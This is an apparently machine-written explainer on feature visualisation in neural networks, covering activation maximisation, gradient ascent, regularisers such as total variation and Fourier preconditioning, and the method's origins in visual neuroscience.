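# Feature visualisation for neural networks: inputs that maximally activate neurons, and what they show about convolutional networks

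## What is feature visualisation, and where did it come from?

Feature visualisation is a method for studying what a chosen part of an artificial neural network responds to. Researchers find or generate inputs, usually images, that produce an extreme response in that part, and treat them as evidence. For example, if the image that most strongly activates one unit of an image classifier is full of wheels, the unit may detect wheels. In the most common form of the method, a program starts from random pixels and changes them step by step until the response stops rising. Researchers call this optimisation "activation maximisation", and many use the term interchangeably with "feature visualisation".

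Feature visualisation is needed because nobody writes down the rules by which an image classifier tells a cat from a car. Instead, a training procedure runs labelled photographs through the network and gradually adjusts its internal numbers so that the right label scores higher. The trained network works, but its builders have only several million numbers and no account of what any of them is for. Most of what feature visualisation has shown concerns convolutional networks, the design that dominated computer vision in the 2010s, and the images make little sense without some idea of how these networks compute.

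### From pixels to class scores

Most of the detailed findings come from studying InceptionV1, a network that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced as GoogLeNet in *Going deeper with convolutions*. Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel is three numbers, for the intensity of red, green and blue, so the image is about 150,000 numbers in total. These pass through a series of layers, each of which computes a new grid of numbers from the previous one.

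A convolutional layer does this with filters, which are small blocks of weights. In the first layer of InceptionV1, each filter spans 7 by 7 pixels in all three colours, so it has 147 weights. The layer places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight, and adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It then shifts the filter two pixels and repeats this until it has covered the image. If the weights are positive in the left half of the filter and negative in the right half, the sum is large wherever a patch is bright on the left and dark on the right. The filter therefore detects one kind of vertical edge, and it does so anywhere in the image because its weights are the same at every position.

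Each sum then goes through a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Without some such step a stack of layers would amount to one large weighted sum, however many layers it had. For filter k at position (x, y) the whole calculation is

a(x, y, k) = max(0, bₖ + Σ wₖ(i, j, c) · p(sx + i, sy + j, c))

where p is the input, w the weights, b the bias and s the size of the shift, and the sum runs over every position (i, j) in the patch and every colour c. The result, a, is the activation of one neuron. A neuron, or unit, is therefore just one computed number inside the network. All the neurons that share a filter form a channel. The first layer of InceptionV1 has 64 filters and applies each at 112 by 112 positions, which gives 64 channels and some 800,000 neurons. Since the neurons of a channel differ only in where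 they look, researchers mostly study the channel.

Later layers work the same way, except that their filters run over the previous layer's channels instead of over colours. A filter that puts positive weight on several edge channels, each at the right place in its patch, can respond to a corner or a curve. Pooling between some of the layers shrinks the grid. Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small window, so the exact position of a feature matters less in the layers that follow.

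A neuron's receptive field, the part of the original image that can affect it, grows with depth. In InceptionV1, a neuron in the first layer depends on 7 by 7 pixels. The receptive field grows to 11 by 11 after one round of pooling and 19 by 19 after the next 3 by 3 convolution. Less than halfway through the network, the widest receptive fields are larger than the image. A neuron near the input can therefore respond only to a small local pattern, while a deep one could in principle respond to a whole dog.

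The middle and upper parts of InceptionV1 consist of nine "inception modules". Each module applies 1 by 1, 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 filters side by side, along with a pooling path, and stacks the resulting channels into one output. Researchers call these outputs mixed3a, mixed3b and so on up to mixed5b, and identify each channel by number, as in "mixed4a, unit 11". The network averages each of the last module's 1,024 channels over all positions, and a final layer computes 1,000 weighted sums of those averages. These sums are the class scores, or logits, one for each category. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

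The 1,000 categories come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used in a yearly recognition contest. The 2014 contest supplied about 1.2 million training images, and its categories were fine enough to separate the Siberian husky from the Eskimo dog. GoogLeNet won, with the correct label missing from its five best guesses for 6.67% of the test images, compared with 16.4% for the 2012 winner when trained on the contest's data alone. GoogLeNet's result used seven trained networks and 144 crops of every image; one network with one crop had an error rate of 10.07%. InceptionV1 is long out of date as a classifier, but it is still useful to study because it is small, with just under seven million weights, and because so many people have examined the same network.

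### Searching for an input and generating one

Weights in the first layer apply directly to pixels, so you can see what a neuron responds to by displaying its filter as a small image, which often looks like an edge. In deeper layers, the weights apply to the channels of the previous layer, and you can't interpret a weight on channel 40 without knowing what channel 40 responds to. You can instead look for inputs that make the neuron's activation high, and there are two ways to find them.

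One method is to search a dataset. The researcher runs a large collection of pictures through the network, records the neuron's activation for each, and looks at the highest scorers, often the top nine. These pictures are called dataset examples. They are real, so the network could encounter inputs like them. They are also varied. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal *Distill*, points out that researchers can look at examples from the whole range of activations, including weak ones.

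Looking at the photographs that most activate a unit has familiar drawbacks. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) gives the example of a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch. The photograph does not show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. More photographs may help, but only if the collection includes birds and branches separately, and even a large collection covers very little of the space of possible images. The top nine photographs may also all be of one type when the unit responds to several. Someone still has to work out what the photographs have in common.

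The other way is to generate the input by optimising an image until the neuron's activation is very high (or very low). Features don't appear in a generated image merely because they usually accompany what the neuron responds to. If only the bird excites the neuron, nothing in the optimisation favours adding a branch. *Feature Visualization* therefore recommends optimisation for separating the causes of a neuron's behaviour from their correlates. Researchers are also not limited to the images in a collection. They can optimise for a neuron, a channel, a class score or a combination of neurons, and Nguyen and colleagues note that, with a good enough general model of what images look like, the method does not need the network's training data at all. However, the generated input may not resemble anything real. Without constraints, optimisation tends to produce noise, and much of the technical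 work on the method has gone into preventing that.

Both approaches differ from attribution, the other main branch of research on interpreting networks. Attribution starts with a particular input and tries to identify which parts of it were responsible for the network's response. Given a photograph that the network has labelled "Siberian husky", an attribution method might return a map that highlights the ears, or the snow behind the dog. Feature visualisation starts with a part of the network and produces an image that strongly activates it. Applying attribution to a dataset example may help to decide whether that part responds to the bird or the branch. Some older papers use the name "feature visualisation" for what is now called attribution.

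### Origins in neuroscience

The idea of looking for the inputs that most activate a neuron predates convolutional networks. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat different images while recording from its primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. One cell fired strongly for a bar of light, but only at a certain position and orientation. Nguyen and colleagues take this experiment as the model for feature visualisation. Physiologists came to describe cells by their preferred stimuli, the ones that activated them most. Further along the visual pathway, they found cells that responded most strongly to faces and, in one famous case, to the actress Halle Berry.

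Hubel and Wiesel chose their test images by hand, but later experimenters automated the search. *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* (DiMattina and Zhang, 2013) describes several of their methods. An early procedure called ALOPEX, which its inventors used on neurons in the frog's visual system, made small random changes to a stimulus and then shifted it in the directions that went along with more firing. Other groups used genetic algorithms, which kept the shapes that drew a strong response from a neuron and recombined them to make the next generation. DiMattina and Zhang are wary of drawing conclusions from the best stimulus such a search finds. A neuron may respond equally well to a continuous range of stimuli, and an experimenter cannot prove that no better stimulus exists. For many neurons, more contrast also always means more firing, so the search is informative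 only if the experimenter holds the overall strength of the stimulus fixed.

Finding the input that most strongly activates a neuron is easier in an artificial network than in a brain. A physiologist can only present a stimulus and count spikes, and the count varies from one trial to the next. In a trained network every weight is available, so a computer can calculate exactly how a small change to each pixel would alter a neuron's activation. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced activation maximisation, which uses these calculations to search for the input that maximises a unit's activation among all inputs of the same overall strength, whether or not it occurs in the data. Erhan and colleagues had considered searching the dataset for the examples that activated a unit most, but could not say how many to keep, how to combine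 them, or which part of each one mattered.

Their networks were small, with three layers each, and not convolutional. Some were deep belief networks, which learn the statistics of their training images well enough to produce new ones. Others were stacked denoising autoencoders, which learn to restore corrupted inputs. The team trained them on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and on patches of natural images of 12 by 12 pixels. Units in the third layer responded most strongly to shapes that looked like incomplete digits or, in the networks trained on natural images, to patterns such as corners.

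The consistency of the results surprised the team. They started the optimisation for each unit from nine different random images, and most of the starts led to roughly the same pattern, although this isn't mathematically guaranteed. They also fed each unit's pattern to the other units, and it mostly excited the one it was made for. The images changed their opinion of one deep belief network. Its first-layer filters looked so poor that the team might have dismissed the network, but activation maximisation revealed orderly edge and grating patterns in its second layer.

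Erhan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no objective measure of whether their images were better than those of rival techniques. On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, different starting points no longer led to the same image, and the researchers doubted that any simple picture could represent a unit deep in a network for large images. But they expected convolutional networks to make the technique workable again at larger sizes, and eight years later *Feature Visualization* published an image for every channel of GoogLeNet. By then Dumitru Erhan had moved to Google and was one of GoogLeNet's nine authors.

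Neuroscientists have since brought the technique back to living brains, using neural networks to generate the images. *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (2019) showed that synthesised images could push sites in V4, a middle stage of the primate visual pathway, beyond their natural range of activity. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026), Wang and Ponce used the firing of macaque neurons to steer two image generators, one for textures and one for whole objects. In the primary visual cortex, the texture search succeeded in 10 sessions out of 10 and the object search in none. In the posterior inferotemporal cortex, further along the pathway, the two did about equally well (67 and 65 out of 106). Units in artificial networks favoured textures at every layer, even the last. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in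 visual cortical neurons* (2026), Karantzas, Franke and colleagues trained networks to imitate recorded macaque neurons, then optimised images for these models and screened 1.2 million ImageNet pictures. Many of the neurons had one feature that excited them and a distinct feature that suppressed them, and a search for the maximum alone would have missed the suppressing feature. However, the generated images depend heavily on the model used. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes models that predicted monkey neurons equally well but differed when researchers used them to synthesise images meant to set a neuron's firing rate. According to *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (2026), by Wang, Prince and colleagues, the models that fail this test tend to produce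 images full of fine, high-frequency detail, to which real neurons respond only weakly. Natural images vary little in such detail, so a model can be badly wrong about its effect and still predict responses to natural images well.

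## How is an input that maximally or minimally activates a neuron computed?

Activation maximisation treats the image as the unknown in an optimisation problem. The weights of the network stay exactly as training left them, and a program looks for

x* = argmax over x of [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here x is the image, written as a list of pixel values, and a(x) is the chosen neuron's activation for that image. "Argmax" means the input at which the expression in brackets is largest, not the largest value itself. R(x) is a regulariser, a penalty that is high for images the researcher wants to avoid, such as noisy ones, and λ sets the penalty's weight. To find an input that minimally activates the neuron, the program maximises −a(x) − λR(x) instead.

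### An example with two weights

Suppose a neuron receives only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, with weights 3 and −4 and no bias. Its value before the ReLU is z = 3x₁ − 4x₂. Pixel values can be negative because many networks subtract the average training image from every input. Suppose also that the input, drawn as an arrow from (0, 0) to (x₁, x₂), has a length of at most 1.

The value z equals the length of the weights times the length of the input times the cosine of the angle between them. It is largest when the input is as long as possible and points in the same direction as the weights. The weights have length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the maximum is 5, at (0.6, −0.8), since 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. The opposite input, (−0.6, 0.8), gives the minimum, −5. The same rule holds for a first-layer filter with 147 weights. Erhan and colleagues noted that the best input for such a neuron is proportional to the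 filter itself. Optimisation therefore adds nothing to a picture of the weights.

Without the limit on length, the activation would have no maximum: the input (6, −8) gives 50, (60, −80) gives 500, and larger inputs in the same direction give still more. A penalty can replace the limit. If R(x) is the squared length x₁² + x₂², then 3x₁ − 4x₂ − λR(x) peaks at (3/(2λ), −4/(2λ)), which is again (0.6, −0.8) for λ = 2.5. A smaller λ gives the same pattern with more contrast.

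The ReLU makes minimisation difficult because the neuron's activation after it is max(0, z), which is zero for every input with a negative z. That covers half of all possible inputs, so by this measure (−0.6, 0.8) is no lower than (−0.01, 0.01), where z is only −0.07. The function is also flat across these inputs, so its slope gives the program no direction to move in. Researchers who want a minimising image therefore use z, the value before the ReLU, as Vogt suggests in a set of seminar slides on feature visualisation. Maximisation can fail for the same reason if the starting image leaves the neuron at zero. Erhan and colleagues avoided both problems by defining a unit's activation as its weighted sum plus bias, before any nonlinearity.

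### The optimisation loop

For a neuron deep in a network no formula gives the answer directly, so the program approaches it in small steps:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and read off the activation of the chosen neuron.
3. Compute the gradient, which lists, for every pixel value, how fast the activation would change if that value rose slightly.
4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image, and subtract the corresponding term for the penalty.
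5. Return to step 2, and stop when the activation no longer rises, passes a chosen threshold, or has had a set number of steps.

Steps 3 and 4 are called gradient ascent and can be written as x ← x + ε(∂a/∂x − λ ∂R/∂x), where ε is the step size. The gradient comes from backpropagation, the same calculation that trains networks. It works backwards layer by layer from the chosen neuron to the pixels, multiplying by the weights and by the slope of each ReLU (one where the ReLU lets a value through, zero where it blocks it). A single backward pass gives the slopes for all 150,000 or so pixel values. In training, the program uses such slopes to adjust the weights, but here it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

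For the two-weight neuron, the gradient is (3, −4) at every input. Suppose the random start is (0.2, 0.5), where z = −1.4, and each step adds a tenth of the gradient. The first step leads to (0.5, 0.1), with z = 1.1, and the second to (0.8, −0.3), with z = 3.6. The third would give (1.1, −0.7), which is longer than the limit of 1, so the program scales it down to length 1, at about (0.84, −0.54), where z = 4.68. The fourth step gives z = 4.86, and z approaches 5 with further steps.

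Shrinking the input after a step is a slightly different form of regulariser. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) writes the update as x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x), where η is the step size and r is any operation that makes the image a little more regular, such as a slight blur. This is more flexible than a penalty because r need not be the gradient of anything. Practical settings vary. *Feature Visualization*, for example, used 2,560 steps of Adam to make its images. Adam is a common variant of gradient ascent that adapts the step size for each variable.

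### What the loop guarantees

The two-weight neuron's activation has a single maximum, which gradient ascent reaches from any starting point. A deep network's activation has many local maxima. With small enough steps, gradient ascent keeps increasing the activation until no small change to the image helps. That point is a local maximum at best, and there is no general way to show that a higher one doesn't exist. The experiments for *Feature Visualization* suggested that results keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, so a run of a few thousand steps probably ends before reaching such a point, while the image is still slowly changing.

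ReLUs inside the network also make the optimisation harder, because a ReLU that outputs zero blocks the gradient through it. *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization* (2024) reports that activation maximisation can miss the optimum even for simple functions built from ReLUs. It proposes taking gradients from a copy of the network with the same weights, but whose ReLUs have a different slope for negative values, to reduce the number of local maxima where the optimisation can get stuck.

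As a precaution, researchers usually run the search several times from different noise and keep the best result or show them all. Agreement between the runs is reassuring, but disagreement is hard to interpret. Yosinski and colleagues found that images from separate runs varied more in higher layers, with a large jump after the last convolutional layer, and took this as a sign that units there tolerate more variation in their input. Some of the runs could also have stopped on lower peaks. Comparing the final activations helps to distinguish these explanations. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) repeated a search from ten random starts per unit. The final activations typically differed by less than 10%, although the images were not identical pixel for pixel. They then blended pairs of these images in the code space of an image generator. In the deepest layers, the halfway blend activated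 the unit less than either original did. So at least some units seem to have several separate peaks of similar height, or a curved ridge of high activation that a straight line between two images leaves.

### Neurons, channels and whole layers

The loop works for any quantity a(x) that the program can compute from the activations and differentiate, so the researcher has to choose one. The narrowest choice is aᵤᵥₖ(x), the activation of the single neuron in channel k at position (u, v). Maximising it changes only the pixels inside the neuron's receptive field, because the gradient is zero everywhere else. For a neuron near the input, the result is a small patterned patch surrounded by the original noise.

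Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* come from the channel objective, Σ aᵤᵥₖ(x), which sums the channel's activations over all positions. Every copy of a pattern that activates the channel adds to the total, so the pattern tends to fill the picture. The repetition comes from the objective and doesn't mean that any neuron in the channel detects repeated patterns.

A third option is to maximise the sum of the squared activations of an entire layer. The gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so a neuron with an activation of 10 influences the image ten times as much as an equally sensitive one with an activation of 1, and a neuron at zero has no influence. This strengthens whatever the layer already detects, even faintly. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) introduced the idea at Google in *Inceptionism*, usually starting from a photograph instead of noise. If a cloud looked slightly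 like a bird, the first steps made it more birdlike, the bird detectors then responded more strongly, and after many rounds a detailed bird appeared in the sky. Maximising lower layers added strokes and ornaments, and maximising higher ones added whole objects. Animals were common because most of the network's training images showed animals. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas. Zooming in a little after each round and feeding the result back in produced an endless stream of new scenes.

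Google soon released the code as DeepDream. According to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018), it grew into a small art movement. The layer objective gives researchers an impression of how abstract a layer's features are. It is less useful for finding out what a particular neuron does, because hundreds of channels contribute to the picture at once and the starting photograph determines which of them dominate.

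### Class scores and class probabilities

To see what a classifier responds to as a goose, the program can maximise the classifier's output for that class. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman did this with a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and as far as they knew they were the first to do so. Labelled training made the task simpler because they knew in advance which output unit stood for which class. An earlier project with an unlabelled network had needed a separate set of annotated images to find the right unit. They maximised S(x) − λ‖x‖², where S is the class score and ‖x‖² is the same squared-length penalty as in the two-weight example. They started from an image of zeros and added the average training image to the result.

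Their pictures each combined several aspects of a class. They contained recognisable parts, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, often repeated, but no coherent scene. Yosinski and colleagues later called the images "slightly discernible". Still, such pictures could reveal what a network had learned by accident. When Mordvintsev and colleagues generated dumbbells with a stronger regulariser, the images included a muscular arm attached to the dumbbell. The team suspected that the network had never been shown a dumbbell without an arm. The approach is still in use; *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) applies it to transformer models that classify microscope images of tissue.

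Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class score before the softmax rather than the probability after it. The probability depends only on the differences between class scores. If the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog both score 5 and all other classes are negligible, the husky's probability is 50%. Raising the husky's score to 7 lifts its probability to 88%, but so does lowering the Eskimo dog's score to 3. Maximising the probability can therefore remove evidence for other dogs without adding anything that looks like a husky. Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximising the probability, and the resulting images were less clear.

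Whether suppression of the other classes is really the cause is less certain. The gradient of the probability Pₖ of class k is

∂Pₖ/∂x = Pₖ (∂Sₖ/∂x − Σⱼ Pⱼ ∂Sⱼ/∂x)

The sum inside the brackets pushes other classes down, but the factor Pₖ in front also matters. If a noise image gives all 1,000 classes the same probability, Pₖ is 0.001 and the gradient is tiny. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this factor is why maximising probabilities works poorly. They recommend maximising the logarithm of the probability, which removes the factor from the gradient and keeps the brackets, and report that this works well together with a strong model of natural images. *Feature Visualization* reports that an equivalent trick gave no improvement over raw probabilities. The advice to use scores therefore rests more on experience than on an agreed explanation.

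Scores also have a weakness, because nothing in the objective makes the image specific to the target. An image that maximises the score for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the score for "impala" too, since the two antelopes look alike, and the impala score can end up higher. A researcher who wants to know what distinguishes a hartebeest from an impala can subtract the impala score from the objective.

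Bladon and Bent faced the same problem in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), with a network that predicts how some 20,000 points on the human cortex respond to video. Maximising the prediction for one brain region alone tended to raise the predictions for many regions at once, so they maximised the region's prediction minus the average for the rest of the cortex. For five of their seven target regions, the best image then produced a higher predicted response in the target than in any of the other six. The exceptions were the visual areas V2 and V3. The V2 image produced a higher predicted response in V1 (0.158, against 0.138 in V2), and the V3 image in V4 (0.251, against 0.179 in V3).

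### Directions in activation space

Researchers can also maximise a combination of neurons. If a layer has n channels, its activations at one position for an input x are a list f(x) of n numbers, or a point in an n-dimensional "activation space". A direction in that space is a list v of n weights, and the target becomes the weighted sum f(x) · v. A single neuron is the special case in which v has a one in one place and zeros elsewhere. In *Feature Visualization*, maximising the sum of a "black and white" neuron and a "mosaic" neuron produced a black-and-white mosaic. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) maximises the plain sum of the neurons that contributed most to a prediction.

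One drawback of a weighted sum is that an image can raise it by making every activation large. Suppose v is (1, 0). The activations (10, 10) score 10, although their direction is 45 degrees away from v, while (1, 0) matches v exactly and scores only 1. *Probing the Probes* (2025) therefore divides the sum by the length of f(x), which changes the scores to 0.71 and 1. The directions in that paper are concept activation vectors, which researchers derive from example images of a concept such as "boat" or "horse".

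Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent a layer's activations using a few items from a large learned dictionary. In *SALVE* (2025), the loop runs each image through the classifier and then the autoencoder's encoder, and maximises the activation of one item. The rest of the procedure is the same as for a neuron.

### Searching without gradients

Backpropagation requires the weights of every layer between the pixels and the target. Nobody has these for a living brain, and a company may not disclose them for a commercial model. Without the weights, researchers have only the activation to guide them, so they often use an evolutionary algorithm. Like the genetic algorithms that physiologists used to find shapes, it makes each new generation of images from the best of the previous one, with random changes.

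In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes at once. For each class, their algorithm kept the image that had received the highest probability so far. At every step it randomly altered one of these images, ran the result through the network, and replaced the stored image for any class where the new one received a higher probability. The results depended on how they encoded the images. When each pixel mutated independently, the median probability was 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though 45 classes reached 99% or more. In a second version, a small evolving network computed each pixel's colour from its coordinates, so one mutation could change the whole picture in a regular way. The median then reached 88.11% in 5,000 generations. Most of the resulting images were unrecognisable, as were those that gradient ascent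 produced on the same network.

Evolving each pixel separately is slow because an image of 256 by 256 pixels has nearly 200,000 values and each test returns a single number, whereas a gradient gives a direction for every value at once. Evolution works much better in a smaller space, so XDream evolves short codes that a trained generator turns into images. Xiao and Kreiman tested it on artificial units, using only the activations, as if the units were real neurons. For the "goldfish" output of one classifier, XDream reached an activation of 72.42 after 500 generations of 20 images. The best of 10,000 random ImageNet pictures, the same number of tests, reached 30.67, and the best of all 1.4 million reached 40.55.

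Real neurons also respond differently each time they are shown the same image, so Xiao and Kreiman added random variation similar to that of spike counts. Their genetic algorithm performed best with this noise. Without noise, a method that estimated the gradient from small trial changes had done better in the deepest layers, but with noise it often found nothing useful. Even when a good image drew only about five spikes, the genetic algorithm found images that activated around half of the units more strongly than any ImageNet picture did, except in the deepest layer. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*, later compared more than 15 gradient-free optimisers. Variants of CMA, which uses earlier trials to choose the directions in which to spread its next guesses, were the most consistent.

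Neuroscientists can avoid this search by following the gradients of a network that imitates the neurons, as Karantzas and colleagues did for macaques. Bladon and Bent used a model of the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces. It predicted that their best image would produce about four times the response of a face photograph (0.339 against 0.080). They did not test the image on a human brain.

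## Why does plain optimisation produce noise, and what makes the images readable?

Without a regulariser, optimisation drives the activation very high, but the resulting image usually looks like coloured static. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues shows an image optimised for a classifier's "bell pepper" output. The classifier labels it a bell pepper, but a person would not recognise one in it. Yosinski and colleagues describe such images as collections of "hacks": extreme pixel values, regular fine patterns, and copies of a motif with no overall arrangement. According to *Feature Visualization*, carefully tuning the step size does not help. A long run brings out some of what the neuron detects, but the fine patterns still dominate.

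Any image is a sum of waves, and a wave's frequency is the number of cycles it completes across the image. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as a sky that darkens towards the top. Fine detail, such as edges, hair and static, needs high frequencies, which are weak in photographs but strong in unregularised images.

### The link to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is a real input with a small change that makes a network give a wrong answer. Researchers can produce one with almost the same optimisation loop, starting from a photograph instead of noise. In the survey's example, a network labels a slightly altered photograph of a school bus "ostrich". People see no important difference between the two photographs, just as they see no bell pepper in the static.

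One explanation is that networks behave almost linearly over short distances. Suppose that, near some image, a neuron's activation is a weighted sum of 150,000 pixel values, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, nobody will notice if each pixel with a positive weight is raised by 0.01 and each of the others is lowered by 0.01. Each change adds only 0.0001 to the activation, but together they add 15. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and typically shift the activation by about 0.04. Ordinary camera noise therefore has little effect, while gradient ascent finds the one combination of tiny changes in which every change raises the activation.

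The neuron does respond to these patterns, so they reflect the network's behaviour rather than a fault in the program. But they are a poor guide to how the neuron responds to photographs, which almost never contain them.

### Checkerboards in the gradient

Near-linearity explains why meaningless images can activate a neuron, but not why they contain such regular patterns. These come partly from how the gradient is passed back to the pixels. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a 2-by-2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 that moves two pixels at a time, so each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight. If the target is the sum of all the filter's outputs, three pixels in each block of four have a gradient of 1 and the fourth has a gradient of −1, across the whole image. An ascent step adds this repeating pattern to the image.

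Overlapping filters also cover some pixels more often than others. The first layer of InceptionV1 moves its 7 by 7 filters two pixels at a time, so away from the borders a pixel falls under 16, 12 or 9 placements of a filter, depending on its position. *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) points out that the backward pass through such a layer is a transposed convolution. Many networks use the same operation to enlarge images, and it leaves checkerboards there too.

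Max pooling has a similar effect. It passes the whole gradient to the one activation it kept in each window and none to the others, whereas average pooling divides the gradient evenly across the window. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) compared the two and found more high-frequency power in gradients that had passed through max pooling, which it names as a primary source of the artefacts.

Pooling can't fully explain the noise, however. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) measured the frequencies in images optimised for a vision transformer, a newer design without max pooling. The images had far more high-frequency energy than photographs, even though their method was meant to suppress it. Images for VGG, an older convolutional network with several max-pooling layers, did not show this excess. *Feature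 Visualization* also says that nobody fully understands why the patterns form.

### Penalties on fine detail

All the remedies restrict the images that the search can return, and *Feature Visualization* arranges them by strength, from unconstrained optimisation to searching a dataset. In between are penalties on high frequencies, random transformations and learned models of natural images. A weak constraint adds little of its own to the picture, but the result may have nothing to do with the inputs the network normally receives. A strong constraint gives realistic pictures, but they can include features that merely accompany what the neuron responds to, as dataset examples do.

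The squared-length penalty from the two-weight example is among the weakest. Yosinski and colleagues apply it by multiplying every pixel by a number slightly below one after each step. This keeps a few extreme pixels from dominating the image. It does little to reduce noise, because it penalises a wave of 100 cycles the same as an equally strong wave of one cycle.

Total variation, which Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced to this work in 2015, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

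TV(x) = Σ ( |x(i + 1, j) − x(i, j)| + |x(i, j + 1) − x(i, j)| )

Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 5, while 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 contains the same values but has a total variation of 1. Penalising total variation therefore removes static and favours flat areas with few boundaries, but it also removes fur, grass and narrow stripes, where neighbouring pixels should differ. Some versions square the differences, which penalises sharp edges more than blurred ones. A sudden jump from 0 to 1 then adds 1 to the penalty, while the same rise in four steps of 0.25 adds 0.25 in total.

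A slight Gaussian blur during the optimisation has much the same effect. It weakens each wave by a factor that depends on its frequency. *Feature Visualization* shows that this is equivalent to a squared penalty that grows with frequency. Many light blurs add up to a heavy one, so Yosinski and colleagues could save time by blurring only every few steps. Blurring softens real edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter reduces this damage by averaging each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar colour, which preserves large jumps in colour.

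### Random shifts, rotations and scaling

Another remedy is to require that the image still activates the neuron after small random transformations. The program maximises

E[a(τ(x))]

where τ is a random transformation and E is the average over all of them. In practice it draws a new transformation before every step.

If a checkerboard of alternating bright and dark pixels moves by one pixel, every bright pixel lands where a dark one was. A checkerboard that raised the activation before the shift now tends to lower it, and over many steps the changes cancel. A wave that repeats every 32 pixels hardly changes under the same shift. When the target is a channel, larger shifts also do little harm to genuine features, because the channel applies the same filter at every position and responds wherever the feature lands. Rotation and scaling disturb patterns that depend on exact alignment between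 distant pixels. For example, a five-degree rotation moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by almost nine pixels.

*Feature Visualization* added a 16-pixel border to each image and shifted the image by up to 16 pixels. It then scaled the image by a factor of 0.95 to 1.05, rotated it by up to five degrees in either direction, shifted it again by up to eight pixels, and cropped the border. Even small transformations were very effective, especially when combined with a limit on high frequencies. Much larger transformations could hide a neuron's preference for a certain size or orientation.

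### Optimising waves instead of pixels

Some researchers blurred the gradient instead of the image. High frequencies then build up slowly, but can still appear if the gradient keeps pushing for them. *Feature Visualization* develops this idea by changing the variables that the program adjusts. Instead of storing pixel values, the program stores the strengths of the waves that make up the image, called Fourier coefficients, and computes the pixels from them:

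x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

Here z is the list of stored numbers, w is a list of scaling factors, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds up the waves. The strength of a wave in natural images is roughly proportional to 1/f, where f is its frequency in cycles per image. Setting each entry of w to 1/f therefore gives all the stored numbers a similar range.

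Suppose c is the coefficient of one wave, so that c = z/f. The effect of a single gradient step follows in three lines:

1. The gradient with respect to the stored number is ∂a/∂z = (1/f) · ∂a/∂c, because a change in z changes c by only 1/f as much.
2. A step of size ε changes z by (ε/f) · ∂a/∂c.
3. The wave itself changes by 1/f of that, or (ε/f²) · ∂a/∂c.

The factor 1/f thus enters twice, so the step is scaled by 1/f². This leaves the step unchanged at one cycle per image and makes it 32² = 1,024 times smaller at 32 cycles, for the same gradient. The high frequencies that plain gradient ascent adds in the first few steps therefore take many more steps to build up.

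This calculation assumes plain gradient steps. *Feature Visualization* used a variant, Adam, to make its images. Adam largely cancels the factor in the first line but leaves the one in the third, so a wave at 32 cycles moves about 32 times more slowly instead of 1,024 times.

Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so changing them independently quickly leads away from natural images. Storing the image as waves also helps with this, because the Fourier coefficients are uncorrelated as long as the relation between a pixel and its neighbours is the same all over the image. The three colours are still correlated, because a bright patch tends to be bright in red, green and blue at once. The team measured these correlations in the training images and used a matrix to convert the colours into independent variables.

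Such a change of variables is called preconditioning. It alters the path of the search but not the activation any image produces, so the maxima stay the same, and a search with unlimited time could still reach a noisy one. Real runs stop much earlier, and preconditioning can also lead them to a different local maximum. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether its method only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser. The method did seem to reduce the high-frequency patterns when all other regularisers were switched off. Combining it with random transformations produced the best images.

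### Learned priors

These constraints make small regions look natural, but do little for the picture as a whole. An image for "bell pepper" may contain many patches of shiny green skin and no complete pepper. Nguyen and colleagues' survey offers two explanations. The network may have learned only the parts that distinguish a pepper from other objects. Alternatively, the search may produce repeated patches because adding another one is easier than coordinating thousands of pixels into one pepper. Starting the search from an average of training photographs, or favouring changes near the centre, helped only somewhat.

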